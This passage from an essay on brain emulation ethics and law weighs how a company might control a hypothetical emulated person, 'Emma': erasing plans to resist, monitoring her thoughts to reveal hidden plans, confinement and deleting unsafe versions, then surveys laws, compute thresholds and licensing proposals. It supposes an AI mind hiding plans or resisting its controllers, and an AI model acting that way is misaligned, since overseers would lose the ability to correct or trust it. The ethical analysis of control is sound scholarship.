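| Erases memories and unwelcome beliefs | Removes plans to resist | Brainwashing |
| Monitors her thoughts | Reveals plans she hides | Surveillance |
| Keeps her in a laboratory and in virtual worlds | Limits the damage she can do | Confinement |
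| Weakens her ability to seek power or improve herself | Keeps her manageable | Stunting |
| Deletes unwanted versions | Leaves only safe ones | Destruction |
| Puts her through betrayal and bereavement | Checks that her values survive distress | Suffering |

Bradley and Saad list three more wrongs: creating her mainly for the company's purposes, making her work without pay or real consent, and giving her no vote or other say in the rules she lives under. They add that a mind unlike ours might suffer harms we can't imagine.

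OpenMind could try to make up for the harm by giving Emma a lot of pleasure. Bradley and Saad reply that a company under competitive pressure probably wouldn't pay for this. They also argue that doing someone a favour doesn't cancel a wrong, and that pleasure for the final Emma doesn't benefit the versions OpenMind deleted. Another defence is that a less scrupulous rival would otherwise succeed first. But if every company reasons this way, they create the race they fear.

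OpenMind could also make Emma want to serve. Bradley and Saad discuss a thought experiment about a conscious space probe that joyfully flies into the Sun because its designers gave it that desire. Even if creating the probe is acceptable, which they doubt, Emma's case is different because OpenMind can't give her the right values from the start. It would have to mistreat her to produce a version that approves of the treatment, and her eventual consent couldn't justify the earlier mistreatment.

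The argument doesn't require certainty that Emma is conscious. Bradley and Saad think it would be unreasonable to assign less than a 1% chance that her interests matter as much as a human's. Even at 1%, mistreating her for ten million subjective years would be equivalent, in expected terms, to mistreating a person for 100,000 years.

An early project couldn't do anything on this scale. Ten million subjective years in two years would take a million copies running at five times human speed, which would require 200 times the computing power that *AI 2027* forecast for the whole world at the end of 2027. Emma needs so much reshaping partly because she's an average of thousands of people. An accurate copy of one kind-hearted nurse would already have coherent values, so her builders would have much less reason to brainwash her.

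Prior consent could reduce the conflict further. People sometimes agree to take part in psychology experiments knowing that the researchers may mislead them, and the nurse could agree before her death to a limited number of hidden tests. Her emulation could confirm or withdraw that agreement. She'd know that tests could happen but not when, which might make them slightly less revealing but much less of a betrayal.

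Confinement is harder to resolve. Bradley and Saad argue that imprisoning an innocent person is wrong however much freedom she has inside. But many people accept quarantine for healthy travellers who may be carrying a dangerous disease, provided it is short and independently reviewed. An emulation's owner could defend a year of testing on similar grounds, but would have more trouble defending confinement with no end date. The two aims therefore still conflict for a faithful copy, though less than they do for Emma. The more an emulation's builders have altered her, the more testing she needs and the less her earlier consent can justify it.

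### What existing laws would cover

Most of these safeguards would be voluntary today. Scanning a living person would be homicide almost everywhere, even with her consent. But someone in the United States can donate her body to research, and the main federal rules on human research define a human subject as a "living individual". A laboratory could therefore scan her brain after death without the ethical review those rules require. It is also unclear whether her emulation would count as living. British law on animal experiments has a similar gap, since it protects living vertebrates and cephalopods such as octopuses but not software.

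Neural-data laws are also a poor fit. In 2024, Colorado and California extended their privacy laws to data obtained by measuring nervous system activity. Microscope images of dead brain tissue show structure rather than activity, and the EU's data protection regulation doesn't apply to the dead. A scan detailed enough to emulate someone would therefore have less protection than the readings from their meditation headband. In its 2025 recommendation on neurotechnology, UNESCO asks governments to protect mental privacy and freedom of thought. Those principles would suit an emulation well, but the recommendation isn't binding and mainly concerns technology used on living nervous systems.

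The EU's AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system with some autonomy that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. An emulated person would probably qualify. The Act's introduction excludes software that merely follows rules written by people, and her owner might argue that the program fits this exclusion because it only applies fixed equations for neurons, but nobody wrote the connections in her brain.

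Most duties under the Act depend on what the system does and are heavier for uses such as screening job applicants. The Act exempts systems that exist only for scientific research or serve only military purposes, which could exclude many of the first emulations. For high-risk uses, it requires that a person can interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, which is sensible for ordinary software but would give an emulated person no say in who could stop them.

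The US states of Idaho, North Dakota and Utah passed laws between 2022 and 2024 that deny AI legal personhood. An emulated woman's lawyers could argue that she is still a human being, now running on a computer, but if they lost, she couldn't own property or sue anyone in her own name. That would rule out the bargains that Salib and Goldstein's case for peaceful trade depends on.

China's rules on human-like AI, in force since July 2026, come closest to describing an emulated companion. They apply to services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of conversation to form emotional relationships with members of the public. The rules protect the customer but not the emulation, so a company could follow them and still reset the emulation every night.

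### When a year of thinking isn't training

Lawmakers often identify the most powerful AI by how much computing went into training it. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and models with those capabilities are subject to extra safety duties. California, New York and Illinois have their own laws for developers of frontier models. California's law and New York's, which takes effect in January 2027, both set the threshold at 10^26 operations.

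Suppose an emulation needs 10^18 operations a second, slightly more than the earlier estimate for an efficient program. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so:

10^18 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 3 × 10^25 operations.

That is three times the EU threshold, but she used those operations to live and work, and few or none of them were clearly training. Even if a regulator counted them all, much would depend on the program, as the table shows.

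| Operations a second | Total after a year | Time to reach 10^25 | Time to reach 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 × 10^19 (updating every synapse at every step) | 4.4 × 10^26 | 8 days | 83 days |
| 10^18 (an efficient program) | 3 × 10^25 | 116 days | 3.2 years |
| 10^15 (Carlsmith's estimate for a brain's tasks) | 3 × 10^22 | 317 years | 3,170 years |

More efficient programs would make emulations easier to copy and steal, and would also keep them below a threshold on running time for longer. Such a threshold would therefore cover the inefficient early emulations but miss the later ones that could exist in large numbers.

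A regulator might count some of Emma's experience as training. The EU's Act counts computing meant to improve a model's abilities before release, so a year of practice for a new job might qualify, though her owner could say the year was only a test. At 10^18 operations a second, Emma's ten million subjective years would take 3 × 10^32 operations, far above every threshold. The current rules are therefore more likely to cover a mind that its owner has heavily reshaped than a faithful copy of a person.

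California's law also covers only models trained on broad data, which hardly describes a scan of one brain. Its heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, which a research foundation might not have. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, but it would first have to decide that an emulated person is a general-purpose AI model.

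### Proposals for filling the gaps

Birch's main proposal is a licence for any company that tries to create an artificial sentience candidate, or whose work carries even a small risk of doing so. To get one, the company would have to follow a code of good practice and, if none existed, pay somebody to write one. He suggests the code should require a justification for the work, review by an independent panel, immediate publication of any behaviour that would suggest feeling in an animal, and openness about how many candidates the company creates. Panel members could keep trade secrets confidential, as such panels do in British animal research.

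Licensing suits brain emulation because it doesn't depend on training. A government could require a licence from anyone who runs a model based on a scan of an identifiable brain, whether in a laboratory, a company or an army. Birch designed his scheme to prevent suffering, so the licence conditions would also have to cover theft, copying and long-term fidelity. The weakness is that armies rarely publish what they are doing, and a company refused a licence could move abroad.

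Bradley and Saad suggest several other policies, including bans on particular designs, funding for research on AI's moral interests, legal protections and a tax on mistreatment. The tax would be based on two scores multiplied together, one for how strongly a system shows signs of having moral interests and one for how badly its owner would be treating it if it had them. If both scores ran from 0 to 1, an emulation with scores of 0.9 and 0.5 would be taxed at 45% of the maximum, and an ordinary spreadsheet would not be taxed.

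Such a tax would give owners a reason to improve conditions, but also a reason to hide signs of bad ones. Birch notes that AI companies already instruct language models to say that they don't have feelings. An owner with access to an emulation's brain could go further and remove her ability to complain. A rich government could also just pay the tax and do what it wanted. Inspections under a licence would deal with both problems better, if the inspectors could speak to her in private.

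Legal protections would help an emulated person most if somebody could enforce them for her. A welfare officer inside the company might do this, but Bradley and Saad doubt that this would be enough, because the company can't represent her in the wider political and legal system. An independent guardian with the right to go to court would have more power. To allow this, states that deny AI personhood would have to amend their laws, or at least make an exception for emulations of people. A guardian could also help her move to a better host, so that she wouldn't have to negotiate alone.

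Linssen and Koene want regulations to set a minimum level of fidelity because they fear that poorer people might otherwise have to accept cheap emulations that leave them mentally impaired. They also want rules on backups and protection from viruses, and clear liability for faults caused by a bad scan or by running someone on an inadequate model. Liability would give hosts a financial reason to test properly, but if an emulation became depressed, a court would need to know whether the host had caused the depression or it would have happened anyway.

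Copies of a person need their own rules. Sandberg asks whether a contract binds both copies of someone who signed it, whether both remain married, and whether both are guilty of a crime from before the copying. Dividing debts and property between them seems fair, since otherwise a debtor could escape her debts by copying herself. Voting rights are harder to divide fairly. If every copy has a vote, a rich candidate can pay for 1,000 copies of a supporter. But if the copies share one vote, each has almost no say, even if they have lived apart for 20 years and disagree about everything. A country could give each copy a vote only after several years of independent life, though a candidate could still have copies made that far ahead of an election.

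Birch also argues for a "run-ahead principle", under which regulation should be stricter than current technology requires, to allow for what may plausibly come next. He wants panels of ordinary citizens to debate how strict it should be. For human emulation, the natural deadline is the first scan, because until then a government can refuse permission without harming anyone who already exists in software. After the scan, the volunteer's brain will be gone, and the company being regulated will have spent billions of dollars and will own the only remaining copy of her mind.
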